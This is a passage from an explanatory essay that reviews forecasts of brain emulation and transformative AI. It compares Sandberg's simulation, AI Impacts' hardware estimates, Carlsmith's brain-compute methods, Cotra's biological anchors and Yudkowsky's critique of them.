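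The median leaves out the 20 per cent of scenarios in which hardware never became good enough. Including them lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50 to 40 per cent, and the chance by 2053 from 25 to 20 per cent. In Sandberg's simulation, the chance of brain emulation by 2050 is therefore below 20 per cent. The chance of having the hardware by then must be higher, because in many scenarios the hardware was ready before the neuroscience.

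Sandberg advised taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses about the inputs, and running 100,000 scenarios does not add evidence. The guess about neuroscience is the hardest to defend. He pointed out that nobody can find comparable projects until they know what kind of problem it is, which is too late for the comparison to help.

Sandberg's forecast also left out some requirements. Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most emulation forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies required, and that the rest may contain the bottleneck. For example, *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists a simulated body and environment as a separate requirement. Under Sandberg's rule, adding a requirement can delay the predicted date but never bring it forward. Energy could be another requirement.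 When he extended the historical trend in computers' energy efficiency, most emulations needed far more power than a brain, and some needed more than the world's electricity production. On the other hand, his forecast could be too late because he assumed that an emulation has to run as fast as a real brain. One that ran at a tenth of that speed could start with a tenth of the hardware.

Which technology comes last also affects how much warning there is and how many emulations can run at first. If it is hardware, Sandberg expected plenty of warning, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals and would be waiting for bigger computers. If it is neuroscience, the breakthrough could come suddenly in a field that most people had given up on. He also calculated how many emulations $1 million would run on the day the technology arrived. The number was at most one when hardware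 came last and usually under 1,000 when scanning or neuroscience did, but in the latter case it reached billions in extreme scenarios where the brain turned out to be simple and the breakthrough came late. These results put numbers on the hardware overhang he and Shulman had described in 2010, though he was unsure how seriously to take the largest ones.

### The same curve on other data

Earlier versions of Sandberg's paper used a different dataset, from *The Progress of Computing* by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2001). Nordhaus had gathered prices and speeds for 107 devices and compared them with calculation by hand. Sandberg kept the results from this dataset in one appendix and added another with a plain exponential, in which computing per dollar grows by the same percentage every year indefinitely.

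| Curve and data | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Scenarios that never arrive | Hardware last, among arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% | 56% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% | 32% |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None | Most |

With Nordhaus's data, computing never becomes cheap enough in more than half of the scenarios, and the median ignores these. They tend to be the scenarios that need the most computing, and in the rest emulation comes early. The median is therefore five years earlier and hardware seems to matter much less, but both results are misleading. Over all scenarios, the chance of emulation by 2059 is about 25 per cent with Nordhaus's data and roughly 30 per cent with Koh and Magee's. By 2080 it reaches 60 per cent with Koh and Magee's data, while with Nordhaus's it can never pass 49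 per cent.

The share of scenarios limited by hardware needs the same correction. The 32 per cent can only refer to scenarios in which emulation arrives, since 51 per cent of all scenarios fail for lack of hardware. Those failures should also count as hardware-limited, which makes hardware the obstacle in about 67 per cent of scenarios with Nordhaus's data and 65 per cent with Koh and Magee's. The two datasets give similar totals but differ in how often hardware prevents emulation rather than only delaying it.

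In the median scenario for 2100, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS with Koh and Magee's data and about 6.4 × 10⁸ with Nordhaus's, a trillion times less. This gap develops over 86 years, even though both forecasts use the same type of curve and extend largely the same history. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) traces much of both datasets back to Moravec's list of machines.

### Hanson's objection to the floor

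An S-curve eventually flattens. Sandberg wanted some slowdown because physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. But his curve describes computing per dollar, so when it flattens, the price of computing stops falling for good.

Hanson objected to this on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepted that there are physical limits and that prices might fall more slowly, but he saw no reason why they should soon stop falling forever at a level far above the cost of a biological brain, which evolution had hardly perfected. That would mean that for eons the cheapest way to produce a thinking brain was to grow one in a womb, which he called "crazy implausible". He added that Sandberg's budgets never grow either, as if economic growth had also ended.

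The figures Hanson quoted, including a median of 2059 and a 10 per cent chance before 2040, match the Nordhaus results, so he was reading an earlier version of the paper. In that version the price was close to its floor by about 2040. He complained that Sandberg gave no figure for the chance that emulation would never be possible. The later paper puts that chance at 51 per cent, which is large enough to justify his complaint. Using Koh and Magee's data lowers it to 20 per cent, though the price still has a floor.

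A commenter on Overcoming Bias defended Sandberg on one point, arguing that the price floor would only mean that growing a brain stays cheaper than emulating one. Computing the behaviour of a single protein, for example, is vastly harder than using the protein, but a program that did the brain's job in some other way might still be cheap. This is a fair point about artificial minds in general, but it doesn't explain why the price of computing should stop falling.

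Hanson's point about budgets matters less than his point about prices. If budgets grew by 3 per cent a year, they would be about four times as large after fifty years. If computing per dollar rises tenfold every four to eight years, a fourfold budget brings the date forward by only three to five years.

In his appendix on the plain exponential, Sandberg conceded that physical limits need not impose a minimum price, because a rich enough civilisation could afford vast resources. A plain exponential has no minimum price, so every emulation eventually becomes affordable. But removing the minimum made the median forecast later, moving it from 2064 to 2115.

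### Why the plain exponential is slowest

Exponential growth is the slowest assumption here, although people usually think of it as the optimistic one. It is slow because a plain exponential has only one growth rate, which Sandberg fitted to data that include a long period of very slow growth.

*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Lila Rieber and Muehlhauser, extended Koh and Magee's data to 2014. According to AI Impacts, computing per dollar in that series rose tenfold about every 20 years before 1940, about every five years after that, and every four years between 2000 and 2014. Averaged over the whole period, a tenfold gain took a little over seven years. A gap of ten orders of magnitude would close in 40 years at the 2000 to 2014 rate and in about 73 years at the average rate.

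An S-curve can fit this history much better. On a logarithmic scale it is nearly flat at first, matching the age of mechanical calculators, and then steep. Sandberg's fitted S-curves were steep around the present, so they continued the recent fast growth for some decades before levelling off. The plain exponential never levels off, but it grows more slowly than computers were actually improving.

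Two smaller effects add to the delay. A straight line fitted to points that curve upwards runs below the newest points, so the exponential underestimates even the computers that existed when the forecast was made. Every scenario also reaches the required computing power eventually under an exponential, so its median includes the hardest scenarios, which the S-curve medians leave out as failures. Counting those failures would move the 2064 median to around 2070.

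Even so, 2115 is surprisingly late. In the extended data, a dollar bought about 600 MIPS in 2014. A budget of $30 million, the middle of Sandberg's range on a logarithmic scale, therefore bought about 2 × 10¹⁰ MIPS. The roadmap's 10²² FLOP/s for level 5 is roughly 10¹⁶ MIPS, or 500,000 times as much. At the long-run average rate, that gap would close in about 42 years, by 2056.

The units may explain the difference. Sandberg describes 10²⁷ MIPS as roughly what a simulation of the brain's proteins needs. That is 10³³ instructions per second, a hundred million times the roadmap's figure for level 6, the next level down. If his program treated the roadmap's FLOP/s as MIPS, all its requirements would be a million times too high, which would move the 2056 date to about 2100. This is a guess, but if it is right, the 2064 median is also too late and hardware's 56 per cent share is too large.

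The choice of curve would matter even with perfect units. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, had already tested Koh and Magee's data, which cover the storage and transmission of information as well as computing speed. In all six series they could reject a plain exponential, because doubling times had been getting shorter. They also tried three kinds of accelerating curve:

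- two exponentials joined at a break, with a different growth rate after it;
- the double exponential behind Kurzweil's dates;
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a particular year and so has to fail before then.

All of these fitted the past about equally well, with differences too small to rank them reliably. They diverged widely when extended by a few decades.

So the 2115 median comes from a curve that the data contradict. This doesn't show that the S-curve is right. The record showed growth speeding up, with no sign of a plateau, so it could hardly determine where one would be. This is why Sandberg's 90 per cent range for 2100 covers 37 powers of ten. At the top of the range, a dollar buys 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second, although Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram of matter.

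Joining several exponentials is a natural compromise. Somebody in the discussion on Overcoming Bias suggested adding a third growth rate to the slow one before 1940 and the fast one after it. In what was evidently his reply, Sandberg said he had tried this and found that if the curve may bend at a future date, where there are no data, it can turn in any direction and still fit the past. He could see only one remedy, which was to assume that the latest growth rate lasts forever, and he found that unsatisfactory. He suggested asking experts about the upper limit instead. That would at least make it obvious that the long-run forecast depends on an opinion about the limit and not on the price record.

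### The price of a brain-hour

Grace (2015) used simpler arithmetic to compare several estimates of the brain's computing power. She priced computing at about $10⁻¹³ for one FLOP/s over an hour, which is $100 an hour for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years. For each estimate, she calculated the hourly cost of running a brain and when it would fall to $100 an hour, the wage of a well-paid person.

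| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | About 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Roadmap, level 4 | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Roadmap, level 5 | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Roadmap, level 6 | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The costs differ by a factor of more than 300 billion, but the dates for the three kinds of emulation all fall between 2027 and 2055. Only one of the five dates is later than 2050, which would be good support for the 2050 claim if hardware kept improving tenfold every four years. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest hardware, graphics processors, had been improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years since about 2011. At one tenfold gain every 12 years, the dates for levels 4, 5 and 6 become 2051, 2099 and 2135. Coyle and Hampton (2023),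 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also found a slowdown. When they took new types of chip and cloud computing into account, it began only in the mid-2010s.

Grace noticed that passing one of these dates is informative. If Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered far more than software, the "robot revolution" should have begun by 2015. It had not, so either the brain does more computing than Moravec thought or hardware isn't enough. Someone who was sure that human-level hardware had arrived without starting a revolution could rule out the view that only hardware matters, and should expect human-level AI later than they otherwise would. But nobody could be sure, because the other estimates put human-level hardware up to forty years ahead.

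### AI Impacts' calculation in 2017

In 2017 AI Impacts used ranges for the inputs to its formula T = log_R(H/C). T is the number of years for computing per dollar to grow from C, its level at the time, to H, the level needed to match human cost. R is the yearly growth factor.

For H it took a brain of 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and divided by its $2.6 million threshold, which gives 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. For C it used 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹, and for R it used 1.16 to 1.78. The ends of the range are:

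log₁.₁₆(0.4 × 10¹⁰ / 30 × 10⁹) = −14 years

log₁.₁₆(13 × 10¹⁰ / 0.3 × 10⁹) = 41 years

Human-level hardware therefore arrived or will arrive between 2003 and 2058. Both ends of the range use the slow growth rate, because slower growth puts the date when computers match the brain further from the present, whether that date is in the past or the future. At the fast rate of 1.78, the range shrinks to between three and a half years in the past and ten and a half years in the future.

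These end points combine the extreme values of the inputs. When AI Impacts used a probability distribution for each input instead, the range ran from 14 years before the estimate to 22 years after it. With a much wider set of brain estimates, it ran from 31 years before to 99 years after. AI Impacts then combined the two results, giving 60 per cent of the weight to the narrower brain estimates and 40 per cent to the wider ones. It put a 30 per cent chance on human-level hardware having already arrived, 45 per cent on it arriving between then and 2040, and 25 per cent on it arriving later.

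That is a 75 per cent chance by 2040, far more optimistic than Sandberg's simulation. The main reason is the brain figure. AI Impacts did not count operations in the brain for its narrower estimate but started from communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a measure called traversed edges per second, which records how fast a computer can pass information along the links of a large network. In the brain the links are synapses:

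1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second, a measure of communication speed, which was within the brain's range. Renting hardware that matched the brain on this measure cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at 2015 prices. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the cost would reach $100 an hour in about 7 to 13 years.

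Measuring communication between neurons is sensible because moving data is often more work for large computers than calculating, much of the brain's material is wiring, and signals between neurons are easier to count than operations inside them. The high end of the range is only 36 times the low end, partly because the measure leaves out everything that happens within a neuron, which is the source of the disagreement between the estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

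AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts TEPS to FLOP/s by assuming that the brain has the same ratio between the two as a small number of computers, an assumption nobody had checked. The 2017 calculation then priced the FLOP/s on graphics processors, which are cheap for regular calculations done in parallel. A set of these chips might supply the required FLOP/s and still pass data around too slowly, so the conversion can drop the communication requirement that the estimate started from.

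If the brain needs level 5, a $2.6 million machine was 10⁵ to 10⁷ times too slow in 2017. A machine at that price would become fast enough between about 2037 and 2045 if computing per dollar rose tenfold every four years, or between about 2078 and 2102 if each tenfold rise took twelve years.

Even the price of hardware in 2017 was uncertain. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015, later updated) put it at between $0.03 and $3 for a billion FLOP/s. The group's 2015 estimate had been about $3, which was 10 to 100 times higher than what it believed two years later. AI Impacts did not think hardware had improved nearly that much and attributed the difference to "error and noise". A hundredfold error in the starting price moves the forecast by 8 years at the fast rate and 24 at the slow one, even without any disagreement about the brain's computing power or future hardware prices.

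### What somebody will pay

The choice of price has a similar effect. Grace's threshold was $1 million, roughly what a machine is worth if it lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour. That is a thousand times Moravec's $1,000. If computing becomes ten times cheaper every four years, the higher price brings the date forward by 12 years, which Grace described as a bit over a decade. If it takes five years to become ten times cheaper, the difference is 15 years.

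The thresholds in these forecasts are much further apart than that. McCluskey suggested a threshold of $100,000 to $1 million an hour on his blog, Bayesian Investor (2017). Over three years of continuous use, that is equivalent to a machine costing $2.6 billion to $26 billion.

| Threshold | Price of the machine | Cost per hour over three years | Years earlier than $1,000, at tenfold every 4 years | Years earlier, at tenfold every 12 years |
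|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | $1,000 | $0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Grace | $1 million | $38 | 12 | 36 |
| AI Impacts | $2.6 million | $100 | 14 | 41 |
| Sandberg | $1 million to $1 billion | $38 to $38,000 | 12 to 24 | 36 to 72 |
| McCluskey | $2.6 billion to $26 billion | $100,000 to $1 million | 26 to 30 | 77 to 89 |

The price threshold matters more when hardware improves slowly, because each tenfold improvement takes longer. At the slow rate, the difference between Moravec's buyer and McCluskey's amounts to more than 75 years. No measurement can settle which buyer is the right one, because the two thresholds correspond to different questions about when hardware stops being a limit. A $1,000 brain-equivalent computer would be in millions of homes, while a $26 billion one would probably belong to a government or a very large company.

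McCluskey applied his threshold to the middle range of the estimates AI Impacts had collected, 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP/s. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, he judged that a buyer willing to pay $500,000 an hour could afford the hardware "approximately now", in 2017. For a rough upper bound, he took the highest figure, 10²² FLOP/s, and assumed that its price of $1 billion an hour had to fall ten-thousandfold, with each tenfold drop taking 12 years. Counting from 2015, that gave 2063.

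Unlike the other forecasters of these years, he then added time for training. He guessed that a learning system would need one to three years on brain-equivalent hardware to match most of the abilities of a five-year-old child, and that developers would have to try this tens to thousands of times before one system could develop to an adult's level. He expected this to take 10 to 30 years from the first use of brain-equivalent hardware, with human-level AI most likely in the mid to late 2030s. A thousand trials of three years each would take one machine 3,000 years, so his estimate depends on how many such machines somebody would pay to run at once.

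## From running a brain to training one, 2020 to 2023

McCluskey's allowance of 10 to 30 years for training was a guess. In 2020 two researchers at Open Philanthropy tried to replace such guesses with calculations. Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to run a system with the brain's abilities, and Ajeya Cotra used that figure to estimate how much computing it would take to train one. Cotra's median date was close to 2050, but it was for a training run that might cost tens of billions of dollars, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had predicted when a $1,000 computer would match the brain.

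### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and tried four methods, which he summarised in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). He relied most on the "mechanistic" method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's cells. A process inside a cell can affect the rest of the brain only by changing the signals that the cell sends out, so a program that reproduces those signals can ignore most of what happens inside. For signals crossing synapses, the sum is:

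10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A model of the brain must also compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which over 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure is enough to run one set of Hodgkin–Huxley equations for each neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 runs a set for each of the thousands of compartments in a neuron, which explains most of the gap between 10¹⁷ and their estimate of 10²².

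Bostrom's 1998 calculation had nearly the same form. It gave a larger result mainly because he assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse, whereas Carlsmith thought a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's estimate falls from 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

Carlsmith doubted that hormones and other chemical signals, which Thagard had stressed, would add much to the total. They might matter to thinking, but most are slower, less precise or less common than signals at synapses. He was less sure how much learning would add, because the system has to pick up new tasks as well as a person does and scientists haven't settled how brains do this. He also mentioned a deep neural network that imitates a single neuron, which could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s if scaled up to the whole brain.

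Moravec had used the "functional" method on the retina. Carlsmith objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, adapt to different lighting, and signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's 10⁹. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying by this range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain from Moravec's retina figure, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ from the neural networks.

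Carlsmith considered the higher range only weak evidence that his own was too low, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires and it is unclear how they would scale up to the retina's million output cells. He made a similar calculation for the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, starting from a program that classifies ten images a second with about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His high-end assumptions gave no more than 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he called the inputs "very made-up".

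The third method uses the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP erased one bit, a computer using the same power could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but with present designs for digital multiplication the limit is nearer 10¹⁹. Replacing a brain could still take more computing than this, because a brain may use little energy to do things that take a digital computer many operations. But several experts were confident that the true requirement was far below the limit.

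The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100, a graphics processor that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' figures for traversed edges per second instead suggest 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at below 10 per cent. His central figure is only ten times Moravec's, but he reached it mostly by a different method.

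### Why Cotra asked about training

A V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020, so ten of them would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $100,000. AI Impacts had calculated that a machine could cost $2.6 million and still compete with a well-paid worker. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, hardware with the computing power of a human brain was already on sale for less than that, although human-level AI did not yet exist.

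Training was an obvious candidate for what was missing. Carlsmith, writing for Open Philanthropy, gave the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore asked when a project could afford to train a transformative model. Cotra counts a model as transformative AI (TAI) if many copies of it would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on effects, so transformative AI is not quite the same as human-level AI.

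Nobody had trained such a model, so nobody could directly measure how much computing the training would take. Cotra used quantities from biology that might be comparable, which she called anchors. For each anchor, she estimated the computing needed with 2020 methods, and she accounted for later improvements in methods separately.

### One childhood

The simplest anchor is the computation a brain does from birth to peak productivity. Cotra assumed this takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in the earlier hypothetical example.

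This was only about ten times the computing that DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. At the price Cotra assumed for 2020, 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this much computing would cost $10 million.

Cotra doubted that training an AI would take as little computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. AI systems learned much more slowly than people. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of practice. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a rough idea of what a face looks like. Cotra also thought training was more like making something than running it. When Christiano compared human technologies with their natural counterparts, the artificial ones typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy but were 1,000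 to 100,000 times as costly to make.

She settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a thousand times the childhood figure, or 10²⁷ FLOP. She then argued that even this was probably too low, because rich companies could have afforded a training run of roughly that size for something so valuable, and none had done one. This argument is persuasive against 10²⁴ FLOP, which was well within their budgets, but much weaker against 10²⁷, which would have cost $10 billion at her prices, far more than any company had spent on a training run. Her final median for the lifetime anchor was 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

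By 2022 Google had used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its language model PaLM. By this arithmetic, that is more computation than a brain performs during childhood, but PaLM was not transformative.

### Horizons, genomes and evolution

Most of the weight went to three anchors that start from the brain's speed and apply what researchers knew about training neural networks. They use the formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

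F is the computing the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. For a language model, a subjective second covers three or four words. D is the number of data points the model must learn from. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. For a customer service call it might be a few minutes at most, and for skills that natural selection improved over generations it could be years.

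Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, on the assumption that human designs would be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. From the proportions of existing networks, she inferred that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Her formula for D made the data grow with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. One reader put the resulting median at 22 trillion data points. With a horizon of one second, training would then take:

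10¹⁶ × 1 × 2.2 × 10¹³ = 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

A longer horizon raises this in proportion. Cotra had no good way to choose a horizon and considered anything from a second to several years plausible. She split that range into three parts, each spanning a factor of 1,000. The medians and weights below come from *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

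| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 seconds per data point | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
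| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computing than the anchors suggest | Not given | 10% |

The genome anchor assumes that engineers could search, as evolution did, for a short recipe that builds a large brain. The model would have about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. With one data point per parameter and about five years of experience per data point, training would take close to 10³³ FLOP.

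Cotra tested this idea on a smaller brain. Mouse and human genomes are about the same length, but a mouse's brain needs far less computing. If genome size determined the cost of training, a laboratory should have been able to spend a few million dollars to train a system that learns new video games about as quickly as people do. Researchers had tried various ways to achieve such quick learning and failed, which she took as substantial evidence against the anchor.

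For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated all the computing that nervous systems had done since the first neurons appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons, and assumed that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Her total of 10⁴¹ FLOP implies about 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects critics' proposals, which differ widely. Nuño Sempere argued that a computer would have to simulate the environment in which animals evolved as well as the animals. Simulating the whole Earth takes 10⁴⁵ FLOP by one method and 10⁶⁰ by another. Ege Erdil allowed for up to a millionfold increase because evolution may have been lucky, and only a planet where it succeeded would have anyone to ask the question. Marius Hobbhahn instead wanted to cut the anchor's weight to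 3 per cent, because evolution is an inefficient way to search.

### From operations to dates

Cotra then needed to know when somebody could pay. She made three assumptions, which Epoch AI summarises:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computing required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
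- After a rapid rise until 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1 per cent of the output of the richest country.

A rough calculation shows why the median was near 2050. Between 2020 and 2050, the price of computing halves twelve times, making it about 4,000 times cheaper. The computation that algorithms need halves every three years, making them about 1,000 times more efficient. Together these cut the cost of any given run about four-million-fold, so a medium-horizon run that would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020 would cost about $70 billion in 2050. That is within the spending limit of one per cent of American output, which was already more than $200 billion in 2020.

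By the same calculation, a short-horizon run in 2050 costs about $240 million, which a medium-sized company could afford, and a long-horizon run costs about $24 trillion, more than the United States produced in 2020. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on the horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty.

The full calculation gave an 8 per cent chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she shared the report for comment, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

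Cotra's 2050 forecast is the closest equivalent in this literature to the 2050 claim for training AI. In it, the cost of training falls roughly four-million-fold. Cheaper computing accounts for a little over half of that fall on a logarithmic scale, and better algorithms account for the rest. The forecast also assumes a budget tens of millions of times Moravec's $1,000.

### The 2022 revision

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. It raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 per cent to 35 per cent, and the chance by 2050 from about 50 per cent to 60 per cent.

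The most important change was that she lowered her estimate of what a model would need to do. She had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Now she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help build the rest. For example, if AI researchers would otherwise need ten years to produce an automated scientist, automated developers that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year.

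This also made short horizons more plausible. A system that writes code similar to what it trained on might not need the long training episodes that mastering unfamiliar skills quickly might require. Cotra gave more weight to simply scaling language models to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of around one second.

One correction concerned only hardware. Her starting figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. At her assumed rate of progress, hardware takes about eight years to improve tenfold, but the correction brings her forecast date forward by perhaps only two and a half years, because spending grows and algorithms improve at the same time.

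Some evidence pointed towards later dates. She was surprised that companies had not found more profitable uses for language models. (OpenAI released ChatGPT about four months later.) New research on the Chinchilla model also suggested that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power of 0.8. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, this change multiplies the data required by about 800 if the rest of the formula stays the same.

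Readers of the *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* questioned this last step. The old training recipe still worked as well as before, so discovering a better one shouldn't make AI need more computing power. It does so only if the forecaster fixes the model at brain size and assumes that it must train on the ideal amount of data. If the aim is a given level of ability, a more efficient recipe should bring the date forward. This is a weakness of the anchors, because fixing the model's size in advance can make the forecast longer when training becomes more efficient.

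### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach of biological comparison in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for roughly human-level AI.

Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that matching their totals gives no basis for predicting when AI will arrive. Engineers could supply a machine with 20 watts, the power a brain uses, long before modern computers existed, and nobody would use that date to predict AI's arrival. He thought the same was true of operations per second. A program might need far more or far fewer than a brain does, depending on how it works, and people who do not yet know how to build an AI cannot say which.

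He also thought researchers would probably find a better method, which would make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers had three decades to look for one.

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date itself. He took Charles Platt's complaint about AI enthusiasts, which Vinge had quoted, and turned it into a rule that forecasts always put AI about thirty years ahead. Cotra's median in 2020 was exactly thirty years away. In an invented dialogue, which *Bio Anchors* reproduces, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy answers that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years. Yudkowsky's character is not persuaded, and predicts that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another biological estimate putting AGI thirty years away.

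The spokesman's answer is a good one if it is true, because the predicted date would not have kept moving later. Cotra's revision fits Platt's rule even less well. Under the rule, her 2022 forecast would have been 2052, but it was 2040, which cut the wait from thirty years to eighteen.

The comparison with watts is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a shared unit is not enough to make two systems comparable. But researchers had repeatedly improved learning programs by giving them more computation, while nobody had made programs more intelligent by giving the same computer more electricity. That is a reason to expect computation to be useful in forecasting, though it doesn't show that the brain's total is the right amount.

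### What Moravec had predicted for 2010

Yudkowsky's example of the trick failing was *Mind Children*, because 2010 had passed without the human-level AI he took Moravec to predict.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought he had got Moravec wrong. Christiano traced the claim to the book's sentence about a $10 million supercomputer, which predicts when the hardware would arrive. He thought Moravec had predicted large effects from AI something like "between 2010 and 2030". The writer Gwern pointed out that in 1998 Moravec treated cheap hardware as something researchers needed before the real work could start. Yudkowsky replied that in 1998 Moravec might have been updating an argument that already looked wrong after ten years.

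Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, went back to *Mind Children* and found a prediction that personal computers would have human-equivalent computing power in forty years, or about 2028. He also found a passage that seemed to say machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or about 2038. He could not find an earlier or more precise date. Both dates were still in the future in 2021, so the book is poor evidence that brain comparisons had already failed by then.

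### Whether computing drives progress

Carl Shulman gave the fullest defence of using computing to forecast AI. He named computing power, researchers' labour and time as inputs to progress. Computing had grown by many powers of ten and labour by only a few, and studies that tried to separate their effects usually attributed more of the progress to hardware. He thought forecasters should use all three inputs but spend most effort on the one that changes most.

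Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that computing power could be so dominant, and asked whether the simple chatbots of the 1960s could match GPT-3 on any computer, however fast. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range in which more computing power improves it, after which the gains shrink. He argued that new algorithms matter largely because they extend that range, and that old and new algorithms may perform similarly within the old one's range.

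Christiano's chess data fit this description. He used the program Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. Somebody could have won that year for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing if they had modern algorithms, or for much less than a thousandth if they had modern hardware. By this test, hardware had improved far more than software. But software looks much more important if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any machine.

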